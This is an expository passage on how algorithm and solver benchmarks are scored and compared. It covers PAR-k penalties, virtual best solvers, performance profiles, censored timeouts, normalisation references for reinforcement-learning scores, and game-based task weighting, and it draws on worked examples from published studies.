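Chen, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems*, checked whether their own ranking depended on $k$. Their program, CL, works out a system's timing rules by testing it from outside, and learns a separate model for each component. They compared it with TOT and TCT, which each learn one large model, on 240 randomly generated systems with a 300-second limit.

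| Method | Solved | PAR-1 | PAR-2 | PAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOT | 89 | 196.0 | 384.8 | 1,894.8 |
| TCT | 175 | 96.4 | 177.7 | 827.7 |
| CL | 213 | 54.4 | 88.2 | 358.2 |

The order is the same in every column. CL solved the most systems and had the lowest PAR-1, so it would rank first with any multiplier above 1.

The choice of $k$ does matter in one of the eight groups of 30 systems that make up the benchmark. There TCT solved all 30 with a PAR-1 of 21.6, while CL solved 29 with a PAR-1 of 19.6. CL leads under PAR-1, but each unit increase in $k$ adds 10 seconds to its score, so TCT leads for any $k$ above about 1.2. Readers can do this check on any table that gives the number solved and one PAR score.

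In another track of the QBF Gallery, the solver QuAbS-CAQE solved the most formulas, 286 against 283 for CQESTO, but CQESTO had the better PAR-2, at 540 seconds against 548. PAR-10 would rank QuAbS-CAQE ahead of CQESTO again. Differences this small hardly justify calling either solver better.

From 2026, SMT-COMP, a competition for solvers whose formulas also contain things like arithmetic, will let a modified version of somebody else's solver win a division only if it improves the original's PAR-2 by at least 10%. This resembles the second view's advice to fix the smallest worthwhile difference in advance, although the 10% threshold does not depend on how much the scores vary.

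Some papers report a confidence interval for the mean PAR-2. *DPER* (Phan and Vardi, 2022) compares three solvers on a problem close to planning under uncertainty, in which some variables of a formula are random and the solver sets the others to make the formula as likely as possible to be true. On 849 problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds, DC-SSAT had a mean PAR-2 of 1,335 (95% interval 1,272 to 1,398) and erSSAT had 1,392 (1,331 to 1,452). These intervals treat the problems as a random sample, so they describe what a different set of problems might give. The stratified bootstrap keeps the tasks fixed, but its intervals look the same in a table.

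### How a scoring rule shapes the entries

Developers design their programs for the scoring rule they expect. Drifters, an entry in the graph-counting contest, spent a fixed 100 seconds preparing each problem before it began to count. The limit was 600 seconds and the score ignored speed, so this preparation did not hurt its score as long as it could finish counting in the remaining 500 seconds. Drifters came fourth, with 110 problems solved.

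Inoue and colleagues later rescored the contest with PAR-2, and Drifters dropped in the ranking. Its fixed preparation time added about 11,000 seconds over the 110 problems it solved, which raised its average over the 139 problems that at least one entry solved by 79 seconds. The organisers note that the team would not have used a fixed preparation time if the contest had used PAR-2.

The rescored ranking is therefore not what a PAR-2 contest would have produced. The same caution applies to testing any published method under a new time limit or score, because some of its design choices may make sense only under the old one.

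### Scores for quality and speed

A valid plan can be wasteful, so the planning competitions also score quality. In 2008 the International Planning Competition's *Evaluation schema* for "satisficing" tracks, where any valid plan counted, gave each planner 30 minutes per problem. A planner's score was the cost of the best plan divided by the cost of its own plan. If the best plan costs 100, a plan costing 125 scores 0.8, and a planner that finds no plan scores 0. Finishing early added nothing to the score, but a planner could raise its score by using the remaining time to improve its plan.

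The International Planning Competition's *Evaluation schema* for the optimal tracks of that year was stricter. A plan counted only if it was optimal, and one non-optimal plan cancelled all of a planner's points in that family of problems. Users of optimal planners rely on the guarantee of optimality, so a false guarantee is worse for them than a timeout.

Agile tracks, which reward speed, came later. In the classical agile tracks of 2018 and 2023, a planner earned 1 for a plan found within a second and 0 if it had none after 300 seconds. In between it earned

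$$1 - \frac{\log t}{\log 300}.$$

A plan found after 2 seconds scores 0.88, after 10 seconds 0.60 and after 100 seconds 0.19. Cutting the time from 100 seconds to 10 raises the score as much as cutting it from 10 to 1. The 2026 International Planning Competition for numeric planning, where problems involve quantities such as fuel, has optimal, satisficing and agile tracks.

Some contests add a score for problems solved to a score for speed. *The Third Open Answer Set Programming Competition* (Calimeri, Ianni and Ricca, 2012) describes a contest for logic program solvers that awards up to 50 points per benchmark for problems solved and up to 50 for speed, also on a logarithmic scale. Like PAR-$k$, such a sum weights success against speed, but the weighting is harder to see than $k$.

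### The virtual best solver

Different solvers tend to be good at different problems. The virtual best solver is an imaginary program that always runs whichever real solver is fastest on a given problem. In the QBF track that QuAbS-CAQE won by solving 286 formulas, the virtual best solver solved 344. A user who chose the right solver for each formula could therefore solve 58 more than by running QuAbS-CAQE alone.

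*Partition Function Estimation* (Agrawal, Pote and Meel, 2021) compared 18 methods for computing a sum over all the states of a probabilistic model, which is usually too large to calculate directly. With a limit of 10,000 seconds, the best single method failed on 61 of 672 problems, but for every problem at least one method gave a reasonable answer within 20 seconds.

Inoue and colleagues use the idea to measure what each solver contributes, in three ways:

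- A solver gets a point for each problem on which it was the fastest.
- A solver gets the virtual best solver's time divided by its own, so taking twice as long earns half a point.
- The solvers that solved a problem share one point equally, so a problem that only one of them solved earns it the whole point.

When the point for each problem was shared among the methods that solved it, diodrm scored slightly higher than TLDC, the contest's winner, because three problems could be solved only by diodrm and one only by TLDC.

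Phan and Vardi instead measured the virtual best solver with and without their own program, DPER. DPER came last of the three programs, with 203 problems solved, but adding it to the other two raised the number solved by the virtual best solver from 475 to 484 and lowered its PAR-2 from 912 to 888. The nine additional problems are better evidence than their significance test (p = 0.00036), which adds little because an extra solver can never make the virtual best solver worse on any problem.

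The virtual best solver also makes methods that depend on chance look better than they are. Suppose a randomised solver takes 10 seconds or 1,000 seconds with equal probability, for an average of 505 seconds. If the comparison includes three independent copies of it, the virtual best solver uses the fastest copy's time on each instance, and its average is about 134 seconds. The copies seem to complement each other although they are the same program.

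### Performance profiles

Dolan and Moré's performance profile uses the virtual best solver as the yardstick for each problem. If $t_{p,s}$ is the time solver $s$ needs on problem $p$, the ratio

$$r_{p,s} = \frac{t_{p,s}}{\min_{s'} t_{p,s'}}$$

is 1 for the fastest solver and larger for the others. A timeout has an infinite ratio. The profile of a solver is the share of problems on which its ratio is at most $\tau$, plotted against $\tau$.

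In the earlier example, solver A has a ratio of 1 and solver B a ratio of 50 on the three problems that A solves. On the fourth, B has a ratio of 1 and A never finishes. A's curve is therefore at 75% at $\tau = 1$ and stays there, while B's starts at 25% and rises to 100% at $\tau = 50$. The plot requires no choice of $k$, and it shows how often each solver was fastest (left end) and what fraction of the problems it solved (right end).

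With more than two solvers the plot can mislead. Here are invented times in seconds for solvers D, E and F on three problems:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| F | 3 | 3 | 1 |

At $\tau = 2$, E is within twice the fastest time on two problems and F on only one, so E looks better than F. If D is removed, E becomes the fastest on the first two problems, and F's 3 seconds are within twice E's 2 seconds. F is then within twice the fastest time on all three problems and E still on two, so F looks better than E although neither method's times have changed.

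This happens because every ratio depends on the fastest solver, which may be neither of the two the reader is comparing. A profile of many solvers can show which one is best at a given $\tau$, but to find the second best, the researcher has to remove the winner and redraw the plot. To compare two solvers, the researcher has to plot only those two. The score distributions in the first view avoid this problem because they divide by fixed reference scores, and PAR-$k$ avoids it because each solver's score depends only on its own times.

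### Timeouts as censored data

If a solver times out at 100 seconds, we know it needs more than 100 seconds, but not how much more. Statisticians call such a measurement censored. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they developed survival analysis to handle it.

Leaving out censored runs makes a method look too fast. A averages 1 second on the problems it solved, but that average leaves out the problem it could not solve. The effect can be large. In Phan and Vardi's results, DPER had the worst PAR-2 across all 849 problems but the best on the 241 where its planning phase succeeded, at 319 seconds against 496 for DC-SSAT and 1,205 for erSSAT. That subset contains all 203 of DPER's successes and only 38 of its 646 failures. Phan and Vardi report both results. The second is useful to someone who can check whether the planning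 phase succeeds before choosing a solver, but on its own it would be badly misleading.

In survival analysis, a curve shows the share of problems still unsolved at each moment. For A, this share drops from 100% to 25% after 1 second and stays there. For B, it stays at 100% until 50 seconds and then drops to zero. The curves stop at the time limit, so they don't show what would happen later. The area under each curve equals PAR-1, the average time until a problem is solved or the limit is reached. This is $1 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 99 = 25.75$ seconds for A and 50 seconds for B. PAR-1 therefore measures the time a user spends waiting, while PAR-2 and PAR-10 add a penalty for failure.

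The method becomes more useful when runs stop at different times, for instance because a machine breaks down. Suppose five runs with a limit of 100 seconds end as follows: solved at 10 seconds, solved at 20, lost to a power cut at 30, solved at 40, and timed out at 100. The Kaplan–Meier estimate multiplies, at each solving time, by the share of the runs still going that did not finish at that moment:

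$$\tfrac{4}{5} \times \tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.3.$$

The last factor is ½ because only two runs were still going at 40 seconds. The estimated chance of solving the problem within 100 seconds is therefore 70%. Dropping the lost run would give 75%, and counting it as a failure would give 60%. The estimate is valid only if the reason the run stopped is unrelated to how long it would have taken, which is true of a power cut but not of a researcher killing runs that look hopeless.

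If a solver is random, its user can start it again after a timeout. Suppose A's four results were four runs on one problem. With restarts, the average time until the first success is the total time spent divided by the number of successes, $103/3$, or 34 seconds. Restarting a deterministic solver is useless, because it would fail in the same way every time.

### When the result is a policy

In planning under uncertainty, a method produces a policy with a value, and a time limit means we must decide what value to give a run that did not finish. Suppose that eight of a method's ten runs produce policies with value 0.9, and the other two time out. A policy that acts at random has value 0.1.

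| Treatment of the two timeouts | Mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Use the best policy found so far (here worth 0.6) | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Substitute the random policy | 0.74 | 0.11 |

A rival that scores 0.8 in all ten runs loses under the first two treatments and wins under the third. Leaving out the timeouts also removes every sign of unreliability from the table, because the remaining eight runs are identical. The 0.90 correctly measures how good the policies are when the method finishes, but readers need the 80% completion rate next to it.

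Using the best policy found so far suits methods that improve a policy step by step, such as Galesloot and colleagues' RFPG. RFPG calculates a controller's exact worst-case value before each round of changes and keeps the best controller. It therefore has a controller to deliver as soon as the first calculation ends, and a late step that makes the controller worse doesn't affect what it delivers.

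The exact calculation also avoids the upward bias from picking the best of several noisy scores. A learned policy needs new test episodes after the selection, but RFPG's stored value needs no re-evaluation.

Some methods have a usable answer in memory but no routine for returning it. Agrawal and colleagues therefore used two time limits. After 9,500 seconds, a method could finish its current iteration and produce an answer from what it had. If it was still running after 10,000 seconds, they stopped it and recorded a timeout.

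They then extended PAR-2 to score answers that are only partly right. An answer that is wrong by a factor $R$ after $t$ seconds scores $t + 10{,}000 \times R/32$ as long as $R$ is below 32. Beyond that, the score rises quickly towards 20,000, the score for a timeout. An exact answer ($R = 1$) after 9,000 seconds scores about 9,300, so it loses to an answer that is wrong by a factor of 16 after 100 seconds, which scores 5,100. Whether the faster answer should win depends on the user, and changing the constant 32 could reverse the result. A comparison of policies could use a similar formula, but would need its own exchange rate between seconds and value.

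When a method has produced no policy, Galesloot and colleagues substitute the value of a uniform random policy. This is well justified because acting at random requires no computation, so a user whose solver fails can always fall back on it. In effect, every method starts with a random policy and has to improve on it.

The rule has two weaknesses. On tasks scored in penalties, the random policy can be so bad that one timeout outweighs all the other runs. If nine runs score −200 and the tenth times out and receives the random policy's score of −5,000, the mean is −680. The rule can also rank a method that delivers nothing above one that delivers a controller worse than random, even though the user of either could have acted at random. Giving every method the better of its own controller and the random policy fixes the second weakness, and the comparison between the two is reliable when the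 controller's value can be calculated exactly.

Many users have a better fallback than random action, such as the controller they already use, and a paper aimed at them could give timed-out runs that controller's score instead. Whichever fallback it uses, the paper should report the number of timeouts per task, because the mean of 0.74 could also have come from ten finished runs that each scored 0.74.

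Researchers can also record how long each method needs to reach a chosen value. A timeout then counts as a censored time, and all the tools for solvers apply. *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2022) allows such a comparison because it lists both an early controller and the best one, each with its time. On a drone task scored by the probability of success, its method reached 0.93 after 3 seconds and 0.97 after 611. A solver that searches through beliefs reached 0.86 in under a second and 0.92 after 1,902 seconds. The belief search was therefore faster to a target of 0.85 but took hundreds of times as long to reach 0.92. It did not reach 0.95, so its time for that target is censored.

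Their table does not fully meet this view's standard. The developers of the belief-based solvers supplied those results from a comparable but different machine. The table records that a method found nothing better after 30 minutes, but some of the runs lasted longer. Under a strict 30-minute limit, the belief search would have scored 0.86 on the drone task instead of 0.92, and under a one-second limit it would have ranked first.

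## Which reference should scores be normalised against?

An average over several tasks needs a common scale, because 200 extra points may be a trivial gain in one game and an impossible one in another. Researchers therefore compare each raw score with a reference. The reference determines how much each task counts in the average, so it can change which method ranks first.

In the table, $x$ is a method's raw score on one task.

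| Reference | Normalised score | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy and human tester | $(x-\text{random})/(\text{human}-\text{random})$ | Atari |
| Random policy and human record | $(x-\text{random})/(\text{record}-\text{random})$ | Atari, less often |
| Known minimum and maximum | $(x-\text{min})/(\text{max}-\text{min})$ | DeepMind Control Suite |
| Worst and best method in the comparison | $(x-\text{worst})/(\text{best}-\text{worst})$ | Benchmarks without known limits |
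| Best known value, or a bound | $x/\text{best}$, or $\text{best}/x$ for costs | Planning competitions |
| A baseline's score | $x/\text{baseline}$ | Procgen |
| One's own method | $x/\text{own}$ | The controller table of Galesloot and colleagues |
| Ranks or percentiles | Place among the methods, or share of a reference method's runs that $x$ beats | Comparisons across unrelated tasks |

Most normalised scores are either plain ratios, which divide by one reference, or two-point scales, which set one reference to 0 and another to 1.

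### How the reference can decide the winner

Suppose method A scores 10 on one task and 20 on another, and method B scores 20 and 10.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Mean after dividing by A | Mean after dividing by B | Geometric mean, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Suppose method A scores 10 on task 1 and 20 on task 2, while method B scores 20 and 10. Dividing by A's scores turns B's 10-point lead on task 1 into a gain of 1.0, but its 10-point deficit on task 2 into a loss of only 0.5, because A's score there is twice as large. B's mean normalised score is therefore 25% higher than A's. Dividing by B's scores instead puts A ahead by 25%.

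Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, warned computer engineers about averaging normalised benchmark results in this way and recommended the geometric mean, which multiplies the $M$ ratios and takes the $M$-th root:

$$\Big(\prod_{j=1}^{M}\frac{x_j}{r_j}\Big)^{1/M} = \frac{\big(\prod_j x_j\big)^{1/M}}{\big(\prod_j r_j\big)^{1/M}}.$$

The denominator on the right is the same for every method, so changing the reference scales every score by the same factor and does not change the ranking.

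The problem also affects real tables. Galesloot and colleagues report their six benchmarks separately, but a reader might well average them. If scores on the full sets are normalised against RFPG, RFPG averages 1.00 and RFPG-S, the version that saw only ten models, averages 0.97. If they are normalised against GA-E, the weakest baseline, RFPG-S leads by 4.66 to 4.36. The order changes because GA-E scores only 0.08 on Avoid, which makes that benchmark dominate the average, and RFPG-S leads there. The geometric mean puts RFPG ahead by a ratio of 1.00 to 0.96 with either reference.

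A single score of zero makes the geometric mean zero, and it has no sensible value for negative scores. It can also hide differences that users care about. A solver that takes 1 second on one problem and 100 on another has the same geometric mean as a solver that takes 10 seconds on each, but its user waits 101 seconds instead of 20. The geometric mean suits cases where all scores are positive and only relative gains matter.

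Two-point scales also weight the tasks. When a researcher averages them, the difference between methods A and B on task $j$ enters as

$$\frac{x_{A,j}-x_{B,j}}{u_j-l_j},$$

where $l_j$ is the score set to 0 and $u_j$ the score set to 1. The lower reference cancels except in the width $u_j-l_j$, and a task with a small width gets a large weight. On Atari, the human tester scored 28.8 points more than the random policy in Breakout and about 69,500 points more in Private Eye. The human-normalised mean therefore treats one extra point in Breakout as equal to about 2,400 in Private Eye.

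### Added constants and negative scores

Suppose one policy earns 8 and the reference earns 10, a ratio of 0.80. If the task's designer adds a bonus of 1 point for each of the 90 steps in an episode, the same behaviour earns 98 and 100, and the ratio rises to 0.98. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020) make the same criticism of ratios in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, noting that a task with scores between 0 and 1 shows much larger differences than one with scores between 1,000 and 1,001.

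Subtracting a lower reference removes the problem. If the worst possible return was 0 before the bonus and 90 after it, the score is $(8-0)/(10-0) = 0.80$ before and $(98-90)/(100-90) = 0.80$ after. *Position* defines its performance ratios this way, subtracting the lowest possible score on each task from both the method's score and the reference's.

When scores are penalties, researchers have to invert the ratio, dividing the reference's penalty by the policy's, as with GA-U on Obstacles(8,5). Averaging these inverted ratios over runs can mislead. Suppose the reference always has a penalty of 100, and a rival has 50 in one run and 150 in another. The rival's average penalty is also 100, but its inverted ratios are 2.00 and 0.67, which average 1.33 and make it look better than the reference. Averaging the penalties first and then dividing gives 1.00.

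A two-point scale needs no inversion. If the random policy scored −400 on Obstacles(8,5) and RFPG's −205.9 were the upper reference, GA-U's −230.2 would become $(-230.2+400)/(-205.9+400) = 0.87$. For the same reason, the usual Atari formula works for Pong, where the random policy averages −20.7 and the human tester 14.6.

### The reference has an error too

The controller table lists RFPG's 1.00 without an error, but RFPG's result on Avoid varies because each repetition starts from a random controller. Galesloot and colleagues mention that a bad starting controller on Avoid takes a long time to evaluate, which delays its improvement.

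GA-U's normalised score on Avoid is 1.10 with a standard error of 0.43. That error includes RFPG's variation if each repetition of GA-U was divided by its own RFPG score, but only GA-U's variation if every repetition was divided by RFPG's average. The table's 0.72 ± 0.00 for SAYNT-U on Obstacles(8,5) suggests a fixed divisor, unless RFPG hardly varied on that benchmark.

With a fixed divisor, the researcher has to add the reference's error afterwards. Let $\bar X$ be the method's average, $\bar Y$ the reference's average and $Q = \bar X/\bar Y$. If the two sets of runs are independent, then approximately

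$$\frac{\text{SE}(Q)}{Q} \approx \sqrt{\Big(\frac{\text{SE}(\bar X)}{\bar X}\Big)^2+\Big(\frac{\text{SE}(\bar Y)}{\bar Y}\Big)^2}.$$

The relative error of a ratio of two averages is the square root of the sum of their squared relative errors, and the same formula works for inverted ratios. GA-U's relative error on Avoid is $0.43/1.10$, or 39%. If RFPG's average has a relative error of 20%, the ratio has a relative error of 44%, and its standard error rises from 0.43 to 0.48. The 95% t-interval widens from about 0.13–2.07 to about 0.01–2.19. If the runs are paired and the two averages have correlation $\rho$, the researcher subtracts $2\rho$ times the product of the two relative errors before taking the square root.

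The approximation becomes unreliable when the reference's average is close to zero compared with its error. Researchers can instead bootstrap the ratio, resampling the runs of both the method and the reference each time. *Position* also describes a more cautious interval, which divides the low end of the interval for the method's average by the high end of the reference's, and the high end of the method's by the low end of the reference's. If the method's interval is 90 to 110, the reference's is 80 to 120, and the lowest possible score is 0, the interval for the ratio is 0.75 to 1.38, compared with about 0.78 to 1.22 from the approximate formula.

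An unusually good average for RFPG lowers every rival's score on that benchmark by the same factor. This affects how each rival compares with RFPG, but not whether RFPG-S beats GA-U. It is a reason to report the reference method's own spread, even though its normalised score is 1.00 by definition.

Using one's own method as the reference makes a table easy to read, since any rival that scores below 1 did worse than that method. This is acceptable for showing results task by task if the raw scores are printed alongside, so that readers can change the reference. It is a poor basis for averaging over tasks, and scores from different papers are not comparable because each paper uses a different reference. Even the controller table uses two, since Galesloot and colleagues divide by RFPG-S when they test controllers on the ten sampled models and by RFPG when they test them on the full set. GA-U's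 scores on Avoid, 0.98 on the samples and 1.10 on the full set, therefore do not show that it generalises well.

### Human testers and human records on Atari

The human-normalised score, which sets a professional tester's score to 1, became one of the field's most common measures after DQN reached human level on many games, according to *GDI* (2021). The reference values have hardly changed since. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses the random and human scores from the DQN work as fixed constants for all 26 games of Atari 100k.

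With fixed constants, papers from different years use the same unit, and that unit adds no noise to a comparison between two agents. The error in the human tester's average matters only for claims about the human, such as "this agent plays better than a person".

The usual summaries are the mean and median over games, which can differ greatly. Rainbow's original results had a median of about twice human level and a mean of about eight times. A few games where machines do extremely well, or where the human tester did badly, raise the mean. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* reports scores above 50 on James Bond for two agents, DreamerV2 and M-IQN. The tester scored only 274 points more than the random policy there, so about 13,700 points are enough for a normalised score of 50. On a benchmark of 55 games, that one game adds 0.9 to the mean, almost as much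 as playing every game at human level.

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, objected that the tester was closer to a beginner than to an expert. They collected world records for 58 games and put them on the usual human scale, where the median record was 44 times the tester's level and the mean was 993 times. Beating the tester therefore does not show that an agent is superhuman.

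One proposal is to redefine a normalised score of 1 as the world record. On that scale, Rainbow's published results fall to a median of 4.2% and a mean of 24.1%, and Rainbow beats the record on only 2 of the 58 games. The proposal also sorts games into classes, from "failing" (below 1% of the record) to "superhuman" (above 100%), so that a few high scores cannot hide poor results on the rest. Some games can go on forever, so their scores are capped at twice the record when computing the mean.

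A fair comparison with human records also requires letting agents play for longer. People set many records over hours of play, while researchers usually stopped an agent's game after 5 or 30 minutes. In easy games such as Atlantis, where a good agent never dies, a time limit makes the score roughly proportional to the time allowed. Toromanoff and colleagues removed this limit and stopped a game only after five minutes without reward, or after 100 hours. In their runs, this raised Rainbow's median record-normalised score from 2.61% with a 30-minute limit to 2.83%, and its mean from 17.1% to 24.5%. Most games had only one run, so the small change in the median could be noise.

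*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) extended the idea by compiling records for all 57 games of the standard benchmark. It argued that even agents that beat the tester on every game were still far from superhuman.

Records are the right reference for claims about superhuman play. They are a harsh reference for anything else, because a record is the best single game anyone has registered, while an agent's score is an average over many games. An agent that played as well as the record holder typically does would still score below 100%. The human tester is the better reference for judging whether an agent has reached ordinary competence and for comparing results with older papers.

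### Known limits and best known values

When a benchmark's designers fix the range of scores in advance, as in the DeepMind Control Suite, researchers can divide by the maximum, so the normalisation does not depend on how well a reference method or person performs.

Normalising by exact minimum and maximum scores can still put tasks on unequal scales. Jordan and colleagues describe one task with scores from −100 to 10, where a random policy gets about 0, and another with scores from 10 to 1,000, where it gets about 20. After rescaling, the random policy scores 0.91 on the first task and 0.01 on the second, so almost any method will seem to have nearly solved the first and failed at the second. Using the random policy's score as the lower reference instead of the minimum gives that policy 0 on both tasks. These limits therefore work best when a random policy scores close to the minimum on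 every task.

If the limits are unknown, some researchers use the worst and best method in their own comparison. The scale then depends on who takes part, as in this invented example:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average normalised score | After adding D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| B | 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| C | 80 | 80 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| D | −900 | 80 | | 0.00 |

A leads B without D. Adding D, a useless method, puts B ahead because D's terrible result on task 1 stretches that task's scale until A's 20-point lead there is worth only 0.02. Such a scale is acceptable only when the set of methods is fixed and contains no extreme failures. Estimating the limits once for the whole benchmark and then freezing them is safer.

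In planning, a solver can sometimes compute the optimal value, which is the most informative reference. In the step-counting example from SAYNT's paper, the controller from the belief search needed 3.9 times as many steps as the optimal one, and the controller from the controller search needed 1.7 times as many. These ratios show how much each controller could still improve, which a comparison with another imperfect method cannot do.

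More often the solver finds only a bound, a value that no policy can exceed. If a controller earns 90 and the bound is 120, the controller achieves at least 75% of the optimum, and it may even be optimal, because the bound may be loose. The best known value may instead lie below the optimum, and it changes over time. In the planning competitions, a plan with a cost of 100 scores 1.00 until somebody finds a better one, and 0.80 once somebody finds one with a cost of 80. Papers that normalise against the best known value should therefore report that value.

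### Dividing by a baseline's score

Authors who modify an existing algorithm often divide their scores by the original's. Most Procgen methods build on PPO, and papers reported the methods' average PPO-normalised scores to show the gain over it.

Agarwal and colleagues plotted these scores and found a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few values were much larger than the rest, so the mean depended mostly on a small share of the games. This can happen when the baseline does badly on a game. Suppose that on two games with scores from 0 to 10, PPO gets 0.5 and 8, and a new method gets 5 and 9. The ratios of the new method's scores to PPO's are 10 and 1.13, and their mean is 5.6, so the new method looks more than five times as good. If the scores are divided by the maximum of 10 instead, PPO averages 0.43 and the new method 0.70.

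Agarwal and colleagues recommend normalising Procgen scores by each game's estimated minimum and maximum rather than by PPO's scores. This bounds the scores and removes PPO's noise from the scale. Readers can still compute a method's improvement over PPO by comparing the two normalised scores.

Dividing by a baseline's score is right when the claim is about relative gain over that baseline, provided that the baseline's scores are precisely measured and well above zero. For comparisons between learned and synthesised policies, a deterministic solver such as SAYNT is a convenient baseline because it adds no noise to the denominator on a given model. It still has to find a controller on every task, or the denominator becomes whatever value the paper assigns to a timeout.

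### Ranks and percentiles

Ranks avoid the question of scale. The researcher ranks the methods on each task, with the best ranked 1, and averages each method's ranks across tasks. Adding a constant to the scores, changing their units or scoring in penalties doesn't affect the ranks as long as the order of the methods stays the same. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) develops this idea using methods from the study of voting, and treats each task as a voter that ranks the agents.

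Average ranks depend on which methods take part. Suppose A beats B on two tasks and loses to B on a third, so A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. If a researcher adds two more methods that lose to both on the first two tasks but fall between B and A on the third, A's average becomes 2.00 and B's stays at 1.67, so B now leads although neither method's scores have changed.

Jordan and colleagues developed a finer version, the performance percentile. A run's percentile is the share of a reference method's runs that score no higher. If the reference's five runs scored 60, 72, 75, 81 and 112, a run that scores 80 gets 0.6 and a run that scores 82 gets 0.8. Percentiles measure difficulty by how rarely the reference reaches a given level, whereas with a ratio, the step from 0.80 to 0.89 counts as just as hard as the step from 0.90 to 0.99. An earlier version compared each score with those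 of randomly drawn policies, but most random policies are so poor that nearly every trained policy would score close to 1.

When ties are rare, the average percentile of a method's runs is the probability that a randomly chosen run beats a randomly chosen reference run. It therefore equals the probability of improvement from the first view, and it also ignores the size of a win. Ranks and percentiles are suitable for showing which method usually wins on unrelated tasks, but not when the size of the difference matters, for example when one method fails rarely but disastrously.

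### Letting a game choose the tasks and the reference

Researchers who choose the tasks and the reference can favour their own method, even without meaning to. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed Nash averaging, which uses an imaginary game to weight the tasks. One player picks methods to get a high score, and the opponent picks tasks to make that score low. At the Nash equilibrium, neither can do better by changing their mix of choices, and the opponent's mix gives the task weights.

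In the earlier example, method A scores 10 on task 1 and 20 on task 2, while method B scores 20 and 10. The opponent gives each task half the weight, so both methods score 15. If someone adds a copy of task 1, on which B is better, the ordinary averages become 13.3 for A and 16.7 for B, and B appears better. In the game, the two copies of task 1 share half the weight and task 2 keeps the other half, so both methods still score 15. Adding redundant or easy tasks gives no advantage.

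Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to published results for 20 agents, including a human and a random policy, on 54 Atari games. After rescaling each game's scores to between 0 and 1, they found that the human tied for first place with the best algorithms, and concluded that machines had not yet surpassed people. The tie is weaker evidence for this than it sounds, because every method with some weight at the equilibrium ties for first place by construction. It shows that, on some mix of games, no algorithm beat the human. To be sure of avoiding such a tie, an agent has to do at least as well as the human on every game and better on some.

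Jordan and colleagues extended the game so that the opponent also picks the reference. The equilibrium solves

$$\max_{p}\min_{q}\ \sum_i p_i \sum_{j}\sum_{k} q_{j,k}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g_j(X_{i,j},k)\big],$$

where $X_{i,j}$ is the score of method $i$ on task $j$, $g_j(x,k)$ is the score $x$ normalised against method $k$, and $p$ and $q$ are the two players' weights. Each method's final score is the double sum over $j$ and $k$, using the opponent's equilibrium weights. No author can then gain by picking a convenient denominator.

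Game-based weights make the results less precise because they are calculated from noisy scores. *Position* compares eight algorithms on fourteen small tasks. With 100 runs per task, its 95% intervals had an average width of 0.183 with game-based weights and 0.150 with equal weights, a difference that would take about 50% more runs to make up. In the 2020 experiment, with eleven algorithms and very many runs of each, the intervals separated the top two algorithms from the rest but could not rank the other nine. The intervals are wide partly because the method for computing them is very cautious. They never missed the true value in the paper's tests.

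Equilibrium weights can also change abruptly after a tiny change in the data. In one of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples with three methods, the weights are close to one half, zero and one half just before a threshold, and past it the first method gets all the weight. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* adds that the final score may depend on only a few tasks, however many the benchmark contains, and that users cannot give important tasks more weight.

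The game still needs a formula for comparing a score with the reference it selects, and the choice of formula can change the ranking substantially. With game-based weights, switching from percentiles to ratios moved Q-Parl2 from second to last of eight algorithms in *Position*, and AC-Scaled from fifth to first. Game-based weights are useful for a large, varied benchmark with overlapping tasks, where nobody can justify a particular weighting and there are enough runs to make up for the loss of precision. A user who knows which tasks matter should set the weights directly and publish them with the raw scores.

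## Can rankings be made reliable at an affordable cost?

Whatever reference a paper uses to normalise scores, its ranking depends on a limited number of runs, and a research group may not be able to afford enough runs to make the ranking reliable. Jordan, White and colleagues argue in *Position* that this is usually the case, and conclude that a benchmark result should not be the only evidence that an idea works.

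They surveyed 144 empirical papers on reinforcement learning from NeurIPS 2022, a large machine learning conference. Of these, 131 compared methods on benchmarks, and only 51 contained an experiment that tested how an algorithm works. Besides the cost, they object that a benchmark table can show that an algorithm did well but not why.

### What 37 million runs showed

Checking whether a confidence interval contains the true value requires knowing that value, so Jordan, White and colleagues measured it first. They ran each of eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, crossing a grid and steering a ball around obstacles. They treated the results of these roughly 37 million runs as the true values.

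They then simulated ordinary studies by drawing runs at random from this collection. They simulated 1,000 studies of each size, and sizes ranged from 10 to 1,000 runs per algorithm and task. In every study, an algorithm's overall score was its performance relative to all eight algorithms, averaged over the 14 tasks. Each score got a bootstrap interval, and a study failed if any of its eight intervals missed the true score. They aimed to keep failures to 5% of studies.

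With 100 runs, the intervals had an average width of 0.150 with equal weights and 0.183 with game-based weights. These are wide, since scores mostly lie between 0 and 1. If two algorithms differ by 0.05, their equal-weight intervals would stop overlapping only at about 900 runs per task.

In small studies, the equal-weight intervals also failed too often to contain the true value. According to the paper's main text, they become reliable above 100 runs, but the plot's caption gives the figure as 50. The game-based intervals reached the target coverage rate with little more than ten runs, but only because they were so wide that they could not be used to distinguish the algorithms.

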